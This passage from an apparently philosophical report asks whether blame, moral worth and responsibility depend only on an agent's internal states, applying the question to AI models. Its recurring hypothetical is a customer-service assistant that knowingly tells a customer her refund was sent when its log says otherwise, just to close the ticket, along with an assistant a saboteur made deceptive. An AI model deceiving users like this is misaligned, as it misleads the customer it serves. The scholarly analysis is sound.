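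Any verdict that depends on intention requires a way to identify the intention, which can be difficult. Take a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Moschella thinks he intends only to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel, not to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how he could fail to regard his self-sacrifice as a means of protecting the others. Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. For example, they might say that a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower intended his death, but that a person who does so to save five people merely foresaw it. The death plays the same part in both plans. A reviewer who is angry about the missing refund might similarly conclude that the mistaken assistant intended to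 deceive. It is therefore safer to identify an intention by what it leads the agent to do in a range of cases than by how natural it sounds to say "it meant to".

### Moral worth

Immanuel Kant's example of an act without moral worth is a shopkeeper giving every customer the correct change, even an inexperienced child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but he deserves no moral credit for it. Kant thought that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, which on a common reading means doing it because it is right. The assistant that tells its customer the truth solely to close the ticket faster is in the same position as the shopkeeper.

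Nomy Arpaly thinks this leaves out too many people. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly considers Huck praiseworthy because he responds to the right sort of moral reasons, even though he cannot recognise them as moral reasons. Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a precise version of this idea, on which an act has moral worth if the reasons that motivate the agent coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act.

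Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that if caring about doing what is right as such earns an act credit, then caring about the things that make it right does not, and vice versa. The choice matters for AI systems because the two views require different internal states. On Kant's view, an honest assistant would need something that works as a concept of duty. On the view that Arpaly and Markovits favour, it may be enough that the assistant tells the customer where her money is because she needs to know.

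Philosophers also disagree about whether credit depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have ignored the stranger if his dog had been there. She thinks the rescue still has moral worth because on this occasion he acted for the right reasons. Fearnley (2022) defends a counterfactual view, on which it also matters how the agent's motives would have worked in some other cases. On both views, credit depends on something about the agent, either its present motive or its wider dispositions.

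Moral worth seems the most promising kind of verdict for the first premise, but it may depend on more than an agent's internal states. Suppose two shopkeepers have identical internal states, and each carefully counts out a child's change because the money is hers. The first gives the correct change, but the second includes a counterfeit coin that he unknowingly took from an earlier customer. If moral worth requires an act to be both well motivated and in fact right, only the first shopkeeper's act has it.

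It seems unfair to deny the unlucky shopkeeper credit for this, and Kant would probably agree, since he thought a good will would keep its full worth even if it achieved nothing. We could avoid the problem by counting an act as right if it is right given what the agent believes, or by giving credit for the motive alone. Either change makes it plausible that agents with the same intentions and attitudes must have the same moral worth. Without either change, the premise is true only of the part of moral worth that concerns motive.

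### Blame and luck

In "Moral Luck" (1979), Thomas Nagel says that a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement can count himself morally lucky if no pedestrians are in the way. Suppose two equally drunk and reckless drivers both swerve, but only one kills someone. Most people would blame that driver more, and the law would punish him more severely. Yet we also tend to think that people are to blame only for what they can control, and neither driver controlled whether anyone was on the pavement.

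The knowing assistant could also have a lucky duplicate. At another company, the bank sent the refund a minute ago, but the log has not been updated. The duplicate reads "unsent" in the log but tells the customer "sent" to close the ticket, and what it tells her happens to be true. It has the same aim as the knowing assistant, but its customer already has her money.

If the driver who kills is more to blame, then degrees of blame do not supervene on internal states. Andrew Khoury rejects this conclusion by arguing that we are morally responsible only for what is internal to us. On his view, both drivers are to blame for the same thing, roughly the reckless choice each made, and neither is to blame for a death. Michael Zimmerman has a less drastic solution. He distinguishes *how much* someone is responsible from *how many things* he is responsible for. The driver who kills is responsible for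 a death as well, but is no more to blame overall.

Both solutions face the objection that they don't take the victim seriously enough. It sounds callous to tell a grieving family that the driver is no more to blame than an equally reckless driver who hit no one. But the cases may feel so different for other reasons. The driver who kills someone owes an apology and perhaps compensation, and the other driver doesn't. We also rarely know exactly how reckless a real driver was, and a death can reasonably make us suspect greater recklessness. Once we know that the two drivers were equally reckless, it is much harder to say what the extra blame is for.

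Nagel would not accept this as a full solution, because outcomes are not the only things that depend on luck. People don't choose their temperaments, or the situations that tempt them. If lack of control excuses the driver from blame for the death, it may also excuse him from blame for his recklessness, and Nagel feared that a consistent use of the principle would leave almost nothing to judge. Someone who wants to stop at internal states therefore needs a reason besides control. One possibility is that blame is a response to the agent's disregard for other people, which was the same in both drivers. (Historicists would add that it matters how a driver came to be reckless, while structuralists would deny it.)

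### Character

In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver argues that a character trait is a virtue if it systematically produces good effects. One of her main examples is modesty, which she thinks involves underrating oneself to some extent. Modesty can be a virtue despite this mistake, because this kind of ignorance helps people get along.

On this account, two agents with the same internal states can differ in virtue. Suppose two copies of an assistant both readily trust the information in their instructions. One gets its instructions from careful, honest people, and its trust nearly always helps customers. The other gets them from swindlers. The same trait has good systematic effects in the first case and bad ones in the second.

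Driver's approach explains why good intentions are not enough when they are of a kind that reliably causes harm. But it would also seem to count someone's malice as a virtue if it always ended up helping the people he meant to harm, which many people will find hard to accept. Those who locate virtue in motive can instead say that he is vicious and that the people he helped were lucky.

Philosophers who focus on motive disagree about whether the evaluation of an act also depends on the agent's stable character. Aristotle held that a virtuous act must come from a firm and unchangeable character. In *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, Luvisotto and Roessler discuss Thomas Hurka's objection that if we see someone kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, we call the act vicious without asking whether he has a stable tendency to kick dogs. Nor would a military committee deny a bravery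 medal to a soldier who died throwing himself on a grenade on the grounds that his act might have been out of character. Luvisotto and Roessler reply that it would be just as strange for the committee to award the medal while noting that it implied nothing about the soldier as a person. They think we can learn something about a person's values from a single act, even if it doesn't show that those values are fixed.

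An act's motive and an agent's lasting traits are both internal, so both sides of this dispute are compatible with internal supervenience. The dispute matters for trained systems because a motive may depend partly on text in the context window, while more lasting dispositions are mostly in the weights.

The table below gives the results for each kind of verdict, assuming the argument's second premise, that internal states determine an agent's intentions and attitudes.

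| Verdict | Could supervene on internal states according to | Could not according to |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible in relation to the facts | None of these philosophers | Thomson, Scanlon, McMahan |
| Permissible in relation to the agent's beliefs | McMahan | Thomson, who thinks permissibility does not depend on belief |
| Whether the agent deliberated well | Scanlon | |
| Moral worth | Kant; Arpaly and Markovits, if "right" means right in relation to the agent's beliefs | Anyone who requires the act to be right in fact |
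| Degree of blame | Khoury, Zimmerman | Anyone who blames the driver who kills more |
| Virtue | Aristotle (lasting traits), Hurka (motives) | Driver |

### Weapons without reasons

These distinctions appear in arguments about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision about each one. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that moral judgment cannot be captured by a list of rules and requires abilities that a robot could not have, such as moral imagination or moral experience. They add that even if a weapon's decisions were indistinguishable from those of a good soldier, it could not make them for the right reasons, so its decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, however few civilians it killed.

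The best support for this comes from the case of a human soldier who follows every rule of war and attacks only legitimate targets, but who enlisted because he enjoys killing. Many people would not want him in the army even if he never harmed a civilian. If his reasons trouble us rather than his results, good results may not remove the objection to an autonomous weapon either.

But this soldier acts for a bad reason, whereas the weapon, according to Purves and colleagues, acts for no reason. We don't usually object to a guided missile for lacking good motives. As McMahan replies to Scanlon, agents must avoid wrongful reasons, but their reasons need not be admirable. A system without reasons meets that requirement. Purves and colleagues could respond that someone has a reason for aiming a missile at a particular target, while nobody may have a reason for an autonomous weapon's choice of one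 target over another. This seems a real difference, though the people who deploy the weapon still have reasons for using it.

McMahan also describes a commander who must choose between two pilots for a justified raid. The pilot with good intentions is incompetent and would probably miss. The other would hit the target precisely, but only in order to kill the children in the hospital next door. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act wrongly, but that the commander may send him because the success of the mission matters more. By the same reasoning, a commander could be justified in using an autonomous weapon that would spare more civilians, even if its decisions are deficient in one respect. The objection about reasons would then count against autonomous weapons without being decisive.

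The claim that no machine can act for reasons is also open to question. The point about lists of rules applies most directly to hand-written programs, and a trained network does not work through a list that anyone wrote. This difference doesn't matter if moral judgment requires conscious experience, but if it requires only states that play the right role, whether a machine can act for reasons depends on which states it has.

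### Moral agency without mental states

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took almost the opposite approach in 2004. They argued that an artificial system can be a moral agent whether or not it has a mind. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, set out the three conditions they propose:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state without this being a direct response to an interaction.
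- **Adaptability:** interactions can change the rules by which the system changes state.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features we choose to observe. If we look at a language model's weights, its rules do not change while it is in use, so it is not adaptable. If we look only at the conversation, the model may seem to pick up new rules, for example when a customer asks it to answer in French from now on.

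This approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on anything we can't observe. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that we can't require internal states for moral agency because of the problem of other minds. We have no direct access to anyone else's mental states, yet we treat other people as moral agents, so it would be arbitrary to demand that machines prove they have internal states when no human could do so. He proposes a functionalist account of moral agency instead.

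On some accounts, a moral agent needs only to look from the outside as if it has intentions. Gudmunsen (2023) replies in *Artificial Moral Agency* that if internal intentions also exist, they are plausibly necessary for moral agency. The difficulty of checking for them does not show that they are unnecessary, just as the difficulty of proving that someone lied does not show that lying is only a matter of how people speak. Gudmunsen thinks a functionalist's best response is that there is only one kind of intention, a functional state, and that moral agents must have it. He suggests that many artificial systems already have it, but concludes that none is yet a moral agent because none is both autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons.

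The refund example supports Gudmunsen on this point. The knowing and the mistaken assistant are equally interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and they do the same harm by sending the same message. Both may be open to moral evaluation under Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but we can't use those conditions to determine that one lied and the other made an honest error. We could tell the assistants apart by further observation, such as checking how each one's answer changes when its log does, but only because this would reveal a difference in their functional states.

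### Objective standards in law

Legal scholars have a practical reason to avoid the question of what AI systems intend. In many areas of law, liability depends on the mental state of whoever caused the harm. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so these rules might let companies escape liability by replacing employees with programs.

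Their solution is to use objective standards, which do not depend on what the agent had in mind. One technique is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another is to ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. The law already treats people in both ways. Someone who knows that his act is substantially certain to cause an injury counts as having intended it, and a careless driver is liable for an accident even if his intentions were good.

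Suppose a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation has to show that the newspaper knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew or was reckless. They compare the model to a defective product rather than to a reckless journalist, and ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model thoroughly and filtered harmful output.

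Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that one reason for the mental requirement does not apply to programs. Courts require proof of a guilty mind partly because people who fear being sued or prosecuted for an innocent mistake may keep quiet when they have something valuable to say. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of punishment will not deter it from producing valuable speech. They answer the objection that readers have an interest in hearing what the program produces by arguing that the law does not protect a malicious human speaker merely because people want to listen. In their view, the standards are meant to make it easier to hold people and companies responsible, not the programs themselves.

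The main reply, from Gervais and Nay (2026) in *The Phantom Agent*, is that the law can sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without treating the system as a person. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Ayres and Balkin could accept much of this, since they already allow the law to ascribe intentions to programs. The difference is that a presumption about foreseeable consequences applies to every program, while evidence of persistent goals may exist for only some.

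### What objective standards lose

Objective standards might work well for the two customers waiting for their refunds. The mistaken assistant's company may have been careless about its payment system, and the knowing assistant's company about training or testing. Each customer could get her money back without having to prove anything about what an AI system intended.

But the presumption about intended consequences can give the wrong result for the mistaken assistant. The company can foresee that a faulty log will sometimes lead to false answers and unpaid customers. If the law presumes on this basis that the assistant intended the customer's loss, it treats an honest error like a lie. We could avoid this by asking what was foreseeable *given the assistant's own record*. According to that record, the refund had gone out, so no loss was foreseeable. This gives the right result, but it requires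 consulting the assistant's internal state, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

The knowing assistant's lucky duplicate creates the reverse problem. It tried to mislead its customer but told her the truth by accident, so she has no loss for a court to remedy. Someone evaluating the assistant morally would still want to know about the attempt, and so would the next customer. A duty to test products thoroughly might catch the problem before it did any harm, but only if the tests looked for a readiness to deceive and did not just count false statements.

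The two assistants also need different repairs. Correcting the log is enough to fix the mistaken assistant, but the knowing assistant needs a different aim. Even a company told only to take reasonable care to prevent false statements about refunds therefore has to find out which kind of assistant it has.

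## Whether the history of an agent's states matters to blame and praise

If the argument's first premise is true of blame, two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame, however they came to think that way. Structuralists accept this. They hold that responsibility for an act, which both praise and blame require, depends only on the agent's psychology when she acts. Historicists hold that responsibility also depends on how she came to have that psychology.

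Both sides usually set aside cases of indirect responsibility. Suppose two drivers are equally drunk, one because she chose to drink and the other because somebody spiked her drinks. They are in the same state at the wheel, but most people would blame only the first for a crash. Structuralists can agree, because the first driver inherits her responsibility for the crash from her responsibility for drinking. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, says that everyone should accept that indirect responsibility can depend on the past. The dispute is about direct responsibility, which an agent does not wholly inherit from her responsibility for something else. If the first premise is to apply to blame, it must also be limited to direct responsibility.

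### Structuralism

Harry Frankfurt's version of structuralism starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that craving not to move her. If she gives in, she acts on a desire she does not identify with. Another smoker has no such reservations and wants to be moved by his desire to smoke. Frankfurt thinks that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it is reasonably well integrated with the rest of his psychology, as far as his responsibility is concerned "it really does not matter how he got that way".

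Gary Watson, another structuralist, objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, so it need not represent what the person stands for any better than her other desires do. He thought her values represent this instead. On his account, someone acts freely when what moves her agrees with what she judges worth doing. On both accounts, whether an agent is responsible depends only on how her mind is organised when she acts.

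Mele (2025) holds the opposing view in *Moral Responsibility*. He defines an agent's internal condition at a time as everything that is true of her psychologically at that time, excluding how she came to be that way. He thinks people are sometimes responsible for an act partly because of how they came to be in the internal condition that led to it. In such cases, they would not have been responsible if they had reached the same condition in a different way and done the same thing.

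The agent's intentions and attitudes are part of her internal condition in this sense. So if Mele is right, the first premise is false for blame, whatever we decide about the second premise and the physical or functional basis of intentions.

### A killer's values overnight

*Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (Matheson 2018) quotes a much-discussed case of Mele's. Beth has always been exceptionally sweet, and seriously hurting anyone has never been an option for her. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of a killer called Chuck, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. She reflects on the desire, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and concludes that morality is a system for weaklings. That afternoon she kills him, following a careful plan.

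Beth wants to kill George, endorses the desire, and judges the killing worth doing, so she seems to meet both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions. Yet many people feel that she is not responsible. Mele finds such cases most powerful when the victim has worked hard to become the kind of person she was. He concludes that an agent is not responsible for an act if four things are all true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
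2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the act attracted her.
4. Because of the change, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she can do so only by drawing on implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

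This is a negative historical requirement, because a responsible agent must *lack* a past of this kind. It is deliberately narrow. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has resolved to stop eating snacks, but he gets a couple of moderate urges a day and usually resists them. A manipulator gives him one more by flashing a subliminal message, and he eats a snack. Mele thinks it plausible that Carl is responsible, if he is also responsible when he gives in to ordinary urges.

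Adding a psychological duplicate of Beth to the killer case makes it a direct test of the first premise. Suppose another woman spent twenty years making herself ruthless, then had her memories replaced with those of someone sweet. This morning she is psychologically exactly like Beth, including in her surprise at wanting to kill her neighbour, and she also kills him. If she is directly to blame for the killing and Beth is not, then blame is not fixed by current intentions and attitudes alone.

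Some structuralists answer that Beth is to blame. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, quotes Manuel Vargas on a version in which she has the evil values for only one day. Vargas thinks she had the control that responsibility requires and acted with ill will, so she is responsible for what she did that day even if she is back to her old self the next. According to Craig Agule, this verdict is uncomfortable because Beth deserves blame for the killing and sympathy for what the psychologists did to her, and it is hard to feel both at once. We may therefore mistake our sympathy for a belief that she is not to blame.

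This explanation is plausible, but a historicist can reply that we often feel sympathy for wrongdoers without thinking them blameless. A man who beats his son may deserve blame for it and also sympathy because his own father beat him. Many people react differently to Beth. They think the psychologists killed George and used her to do it.

### Taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive historical requirement, on which a responsible agent must *have* a past of the right kind. They focus on the mechanism that produces an act, such as deliberation or unreflective habit. The mechanism must be responsive to reasons, which means that an agent acting on it would recognise reasons in a stable pattern and would act differently in at least one situation. They do not require it to respond to every reason, since then nobody could be responsible for a weak-willed act,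 in which someone sees a good reason and ignores it.

On Fischer and Ravizza's view, the mechanism must also be the agent's own, and people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, an agent must see that her choices have effects in the world, regard herself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. A child might get this evidence by noticing what happens when she breaks a toy or helps a friend. Fischer and Ravizza think that a manipulated agent acts from a new mechanism for which she has not taken responsibility.

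Mele thinks this requirement is too strong. His example is Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. Overnight, brain surgery gives him the opposite belief without drawing on any of his experience. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would say that he deserves none. Even someone who thinks Phil needs the new belief to be responsible may doubt that he must have learned it from his own past actions.

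The contrast with Beth suggests that implanting a state does not in itself remove responsibility. Phil's surgery changed his opinion of himself but left intact the kindness that moved him, whereas Beth lost the values that would have stopped her.

### Agents without a past

Historicists also have to decide what to say about agents who have no past. Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can discard any of her values at will. Michael McKenna's Suzie Instant has just been created as a healthy woman, indistinguishable from an ordinary thirty-year-old, with false beliefs about a life she never lived. If either of them does something kind in her first minute, we may be inclined to give her credit, though she has never acted before.

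Mele does not claim that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of what thoughts are about, which the next section discusses, a being who appeared in this way would have no thoughts and so could not act. But Mele accepts that if Athena is possible, her case refutes every positive historical requirement, since any such requirement implies that nobody can be responsible for a first act. Her case does not refute his own requirement, because she has never had a good character for anyone to erase and so the four conditions do not apply to her.

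Mele also describes agents that avoid Davidson's worry. Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one a copy of a living person's complete psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting being, which Mele calls a minuteling, can live for no more than a minute. Its beliefs and values have an ordinary causal connection to the world because they come from someone who acquired them in the ordinary way. Suppose a minuteling and the person it was copied from face the same moral decision at the same moment. Mele is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible for what it decides. Someone could also dispute that the decision is its first act, by arguing that the minuteling and the original are one person in two places when the copy is made.

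Mele suggests that stories about instant agents are so hard to judge because they often combine an agent's first act with extreme adult behaviour, such as a gruesome murder, and we have no practice in judging that combination. The first act for which an ordinary child is at all responsible is usually something small, such as helping a playmate find his shoes.

A copy of a language model at the start of a conversation is in some ways like a minuteling. It begins with dispositions it did not acquire by acting in that conversation, and it may stop running soon after its first reply. If a positive historical requirement is correct, we have to decide whether the copy inherits the history of other copies before we can blame it for anything. A negative requirement does not raise this problem for a copy with no relevant past.

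### Luck in one's character

Nagel used the term constitutive luck for luck in being the kind of person one is. Cyr uses it to argue against both kinds of historicism:

1. Agents whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do.
2. There is no relevant difference between these agents and agents whom others have manipulated in certain ways.

   *So* such manipulated agents can be responsible, and historicism is false.

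The argument's first premise rests on the fact that each of us began to exist. If we are responsible for anything, there was a first act we were responsible for, and nothing we had responsibly done before it had shaped our characters. Anyone who denies that we could be responsible for that act comes close to denying that people are ever responsible.

The second premise is more contentious. Children's first responsible acts are less serious than murder, but we can remove that difference by supposing that manipulators caused an adult to tell her father a minor lie. Adults also have greater abilities than children, but it would be strange if that made them less responsible. The most promising difference is that Beth lost a character she had shaped for herself, and a child has no such character to lose.

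Cyr replies with some of Arpaly's examples of people who change profoundly without choosing to. A devoted partygoer becomes devoted to work when his hormones "dry up". Someone who never wanted a child starts to value parenthood the moment hers is born. An atheist finds religion after a time of extreme loneliness and pain. They may all have lost values they had worked to acquire, but we still hold them responsible for what they do next. Arpaly asks why an evil person's influence should excuse someone if an equally irrational influence from an unlucky accident would not.

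This is a serious problem for Mele, whose third condition covers manipulation but not accidents. He could widen the condition to cover any sudden change that the agent did not control, but then he would have to excuse many ordinary converts too. Or he could say that manipulation matters because the manipulators are responsible for the act. But two people can each be fully responsible for the same act, so the manipulators' guilt does not show that Beth is innocent.

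Mele replies that an ordinary child has some control over her values even before she is responsible for anything, because she learns from the results of what she does and adjusts her behaviour. In his example, Mickey is a nice little boy about to perform the first act for which he is responsible, a kindness to a playmate. Mike was a rascal until manipulators gave him Mickey's values the night before, and he does the same kind thing. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit. If the manipulators had instead given Mickey the rascal's values, Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next day.

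Cyr answers that if a child was not responsible for the control she had over her values, it should not matter whether that control came from her, from someone else or from nobody. Two children with the same values and abilities should then be equally responsible. Each philosopher reports an intuition that the other does not share. Mele's four conditions also do not cover Mike, who was never responsible for his old values. If Mike deserves no credit, the reason must be broader than those conditions.

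### Degrees of responsibility

Cyr allows that Beth may be less blameworthy than someone who made herself a killer. On his view, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism, an agent's psychology when she acts determines *whether* she is responsible, but her history can affect *how* responsible she is. He argues that responsibility requires control, which comes in degrees. The more someone's character is a matter of luck, the less control she has over acts that come from it. People gain control gradually by reflecting on their values, revising them and acting on them.

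Cyr compares two children who show the same kindness to a sibling from the same character. Tony's character is entirely a matter of luck, but Anthony has at some point endorsed the value he places on friendship with his siblings. Cyr thinks Anthony is more responsible for the kind act. He does not accept the usual structuralist answer that the two are equally responsible for the act and the only difference is that Anthony is also responsible for his character. We similarly blame a film's villain less, without excusing him completely, when we learn about his terrible childhood.

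Cyr also thinks his view explains the cases between Carl and Beth better than Mele's does. Manipulation can range from a subliminal message that slightly strengthens an urge to one that makes the result certain. If a weak message leaves Carl fully responsible and complete manipulation removes all responsibility, there may have to be a sharp cut-off somewhere in between. On Cyr's view, responsibility can decrease gradually. Cyr acknowledges that Mele could allow degrees too. But Cyr's view also explains how manipulated people regain responsibility, since it holds that they are a little responsible at once and become more so as they reflect on their new values.

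However, this only partly defends the first premise. If history affects the degree of responsibility, two agents with the same current intentions and attitudes can deserve different amounts of blame. Internal states would then determine only whether an agent is responsible at all.

A structuralist can resist even this concession by denying that responsibility varies with control. McKenna suggested to Cyr that responsibility might instead vary with the quality of the agent's will. Two people who do the same wrong with the same ill will may seem equally blameworthy, even if one had more control. On that view, luck in what character a person has seems no more a reason to reduce blame than luck in whether a swerving car hits anyone. If blame instead responds to how the agent used her control, both kinds of luck may matter.

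### Coherence instead of history

Matheson tries to explain why manipulation excuses people without appealing to their past. He agrees with historicists that an agent must own the states she acts on, but thinks ownership depends on how those states fit with the rest of her current psychology. A state is hers if it belongs to, or is partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. To explain coherence, he imagines an ideal narrator who knows everything about the agent's mind and tries to tell an intelligible story about her act, drawing on her apparent memories, emotions and plans as well as her immediate motive.

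For example, Larry goes to a stage hypnotist hoping to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist implants a few mental states that cause him to rob a bank the next day. Larry wants to rob the bank and wants to have that desire, but nothing else in his mind explains it. According to Matheson, he does not own the desire and so is not responsible. Harry robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist only makes his usual reasons more vivid. Harry is responsible, just as he would be if a motivational poster had made those reasons more vivid.

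Coherence in this sense does not require consistency. Someone who is ambivalent about charity may be responsible both for giving on Monday and for refusing on Tuesday. Coherence also does not require true memories, so an instant agent could have it.

Matheson thinks Beth probably lacks it. She remembers a lifetime of kindness, which does not explain her new values, and any previously sweet person who woke up wanting to kill would surely be horrified, not just surprised. If the psychologists also gave her false memories to match her new values, he thinks she would be responsible. But on a psychological account of personal identity she would no longer be the same person, so we could blame the new Beth without blaming the old one.

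If Matheson is right, historicists have judged many of the cases correctly, but their judgments are compatible with the first premise. Larry and his intrinsic duplicate are equally incoherent, so neither is responsible. Matheson's view is weakest on small additions. In a footnote, he accepts that a single false memory explaining the change, such as one of a religious conversion, would arguably be enough to make Beth responsible. But it is hard to believe that a second deception by the psychologists could make her *more* blameworthy for the killing that followed the first.

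### Is blameworthiness intrinsic?

The first premise would have independent support if we could show that blameworthiness for an intention is an intrinsic property, since intrinsic duplicates would then share it. Bailey's Inside Out argument (2021) begins from this claim. It is meant to prove that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if the laws of nature and the state of the world at any moment allow only one future. Seymour (2022), in *Against the inside out argument*, sets out its six steps, which concern a woman called Jo who has an unkind intention:

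1. Jo's responsibility for her bad intention is intrinsic to her.
2. Whether determinism is true is extrinsic to her.
3. If it is extrinsic to her, she has an intrinsic duplicate in a deterministic world.
4. So she has a duplicate in a deterministic world.
5. So she has a morally responsible duplicate in a deterministic world.
6. So someone could be responsible even if determinism were true.

Bailey supports the first step by saying that making Jo blameless would require changing something about Jo herself, such as removing her intention. Putting her in different surroundings would not be enough.

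Seymour objects that the argument is invalid because step 5 does not follow from step 4. Intrinsic properties may be dispositions, which manifest only in the right conditions. A fragile vase breaks when someone hits it, but an exact duplicate might not break if a wizard protected it or the laws of nature were different. Similarly, responsibility might be a disposition that manifests only in a world where determinism is false. Jo's duplicate could then have all her intrinsic properties and still not be blameworthy.

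This seems to be a good objection to the argument because Seymour's example casts doubt on the first step, that being blameworthy is an intrinsic property. The next step is valid, since if the property is intrinsic, Jo's duplicate must have it. But perhaps only a readiness to be blameworthy is intrinsic to Jo, just as the protected vase is still fragile. Actual blameworthiness, like actual breaking, would then depend on conditions outside her.

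Seymour's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Suppose Martians directly cause Jo's duplicate to have the same intention. Whether they did so is extrinsic to her. By the same reasoning, she is just as blameworthy as Jo, though most philosophers think someone directly manipulated in this way is clearly not responsible. Bailey might reply that she is not a true duplicate because her intention has the wrong causal history. But then an opponent could say the same of a duplicate in a deterministic world, and Bailey's argument would fail.

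Seymour's objection won't persuade anyone who shares Frankfurt's view, because they can accept that the Martians' victim is blameworthy, as she thinks Bailey must. But it does show that Bailey's argument can't settle the dispute about history, since its first step assumes that history is irrelevant to responsibility for an intention.

### The agent's surroundings

Michelle Ciurria argues from social psychology that responsibility depends on an agent's environment as well as her history. Experiments seem to show that minor features of a situation can strongly affect whether people behave well. In a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 14 of the 16 people who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with only one of the 25 who had found nothing.

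Research of this kind has a mixed record. Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the dime experiment two years later and found no such effect. Stanley Milgram's findings on obedience have been replicated more successfully. In his experiments, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the stranger first demanded to be released. Seventy per cent of the participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. It is therefore reasonable to think that strong social pressure affects conduct, but not that finding a coin usually determines whether someone will be kind.

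Even well-confirmed effects do not refute the first premise by themselves. An experimenter's orders change what the participant feels and believes, so a participant under pressure is not a psychological duplicate of one who isn't. A better test would compare two agents with the same internal states but different opportunities. Suppose two clerks each decide not to bother checking whether a refund went out. Unknown to the second, the payment system is down, so she could not have found out anyway. Only the first clerk is responsible for failing to find out, but both seem equally to blame for deciding not to check. As with Zimmerman's two drivers, their circumstances affect what each is responsible for, though not obviously how much blame each deserves.

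### The sabotaged assistant

If we assume, for the sake of argument, that such systems can be responsible for what they do, these theories imply different verdicts on the two duplicate assistants from the start of the report. One became deceptive through ordinary training, and the other was truthful until a saboteur made it deceptive.

Mele's four conditions do not excuse the sabotaged assistant, because it was probably never responsible for its earlier truthfulness in the way that the second condition requires. It resembles Mike, the little rascal, more than it resembles Beth. The considerations that lead Mele to deny Mike credit would also count against blaming it: the saboteur gave it aims very different from its old ones, and it would not have deceived anyone otherwise. (Whether ordinary training should count as manipulation too is a question for a later section.)

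On Cyr's view, the two assistants are equally responsible if neither has done anything responsibly to shape its own character. Both would be only slightly responsible, like a child at the beginning of her moral life. Matheson's condition also gives the same result for both, since duplicates are equally coherent, but it might excuse both if their readiness to deceive did not fit with their other states.

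A historicist who excuses only the sabotaged assistant can still evaluate the two assistants' motives alike. Seymour, following J. J. C. Smart, distinguishes blaming someone for an intention from grading the intention, much as we might grade apples. Beth's intention to kill George is vicious even if only the psychologists are to blame for it. Similarly, both assistants aim to mislead customers, and that aim is equally bad in each. The first premise can therefore be true of how we evaluate motives even if historicism is true of blame. A company could judge the sabotaged assistant's aim to be bad, and take the assistant out of service, without deciding whether it was responsible for having that aim.

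## Whether intentions are fixed by internal states

Even a historicist can agree that the sabotaged assistant and its duplicate have equally bad aims. But this assumes that exact duplicates have the same aims, which follows from the argument's second premise, that intentions and attitudes cannot differ without a difference in internal functional states. Some philosophers reject this premise because they think what an intention is about depends partly on things outside the agent. Others think a state can do everything an intention does and still not be one.

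### What an intention is

A woman may want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, knowing that she can't do both. It is rational for her to have both desires, but it would be irrational to *intend* to do both. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, uses this contrast to argue that intentions are a distinct kind of mental state and not a combination of desires and beliefs. On his account, intentions are usually parts of plans. People use plans to coordinate their actions over time and with each other, and a plan is of little use for this if the planner believes she can't carry out all of it.

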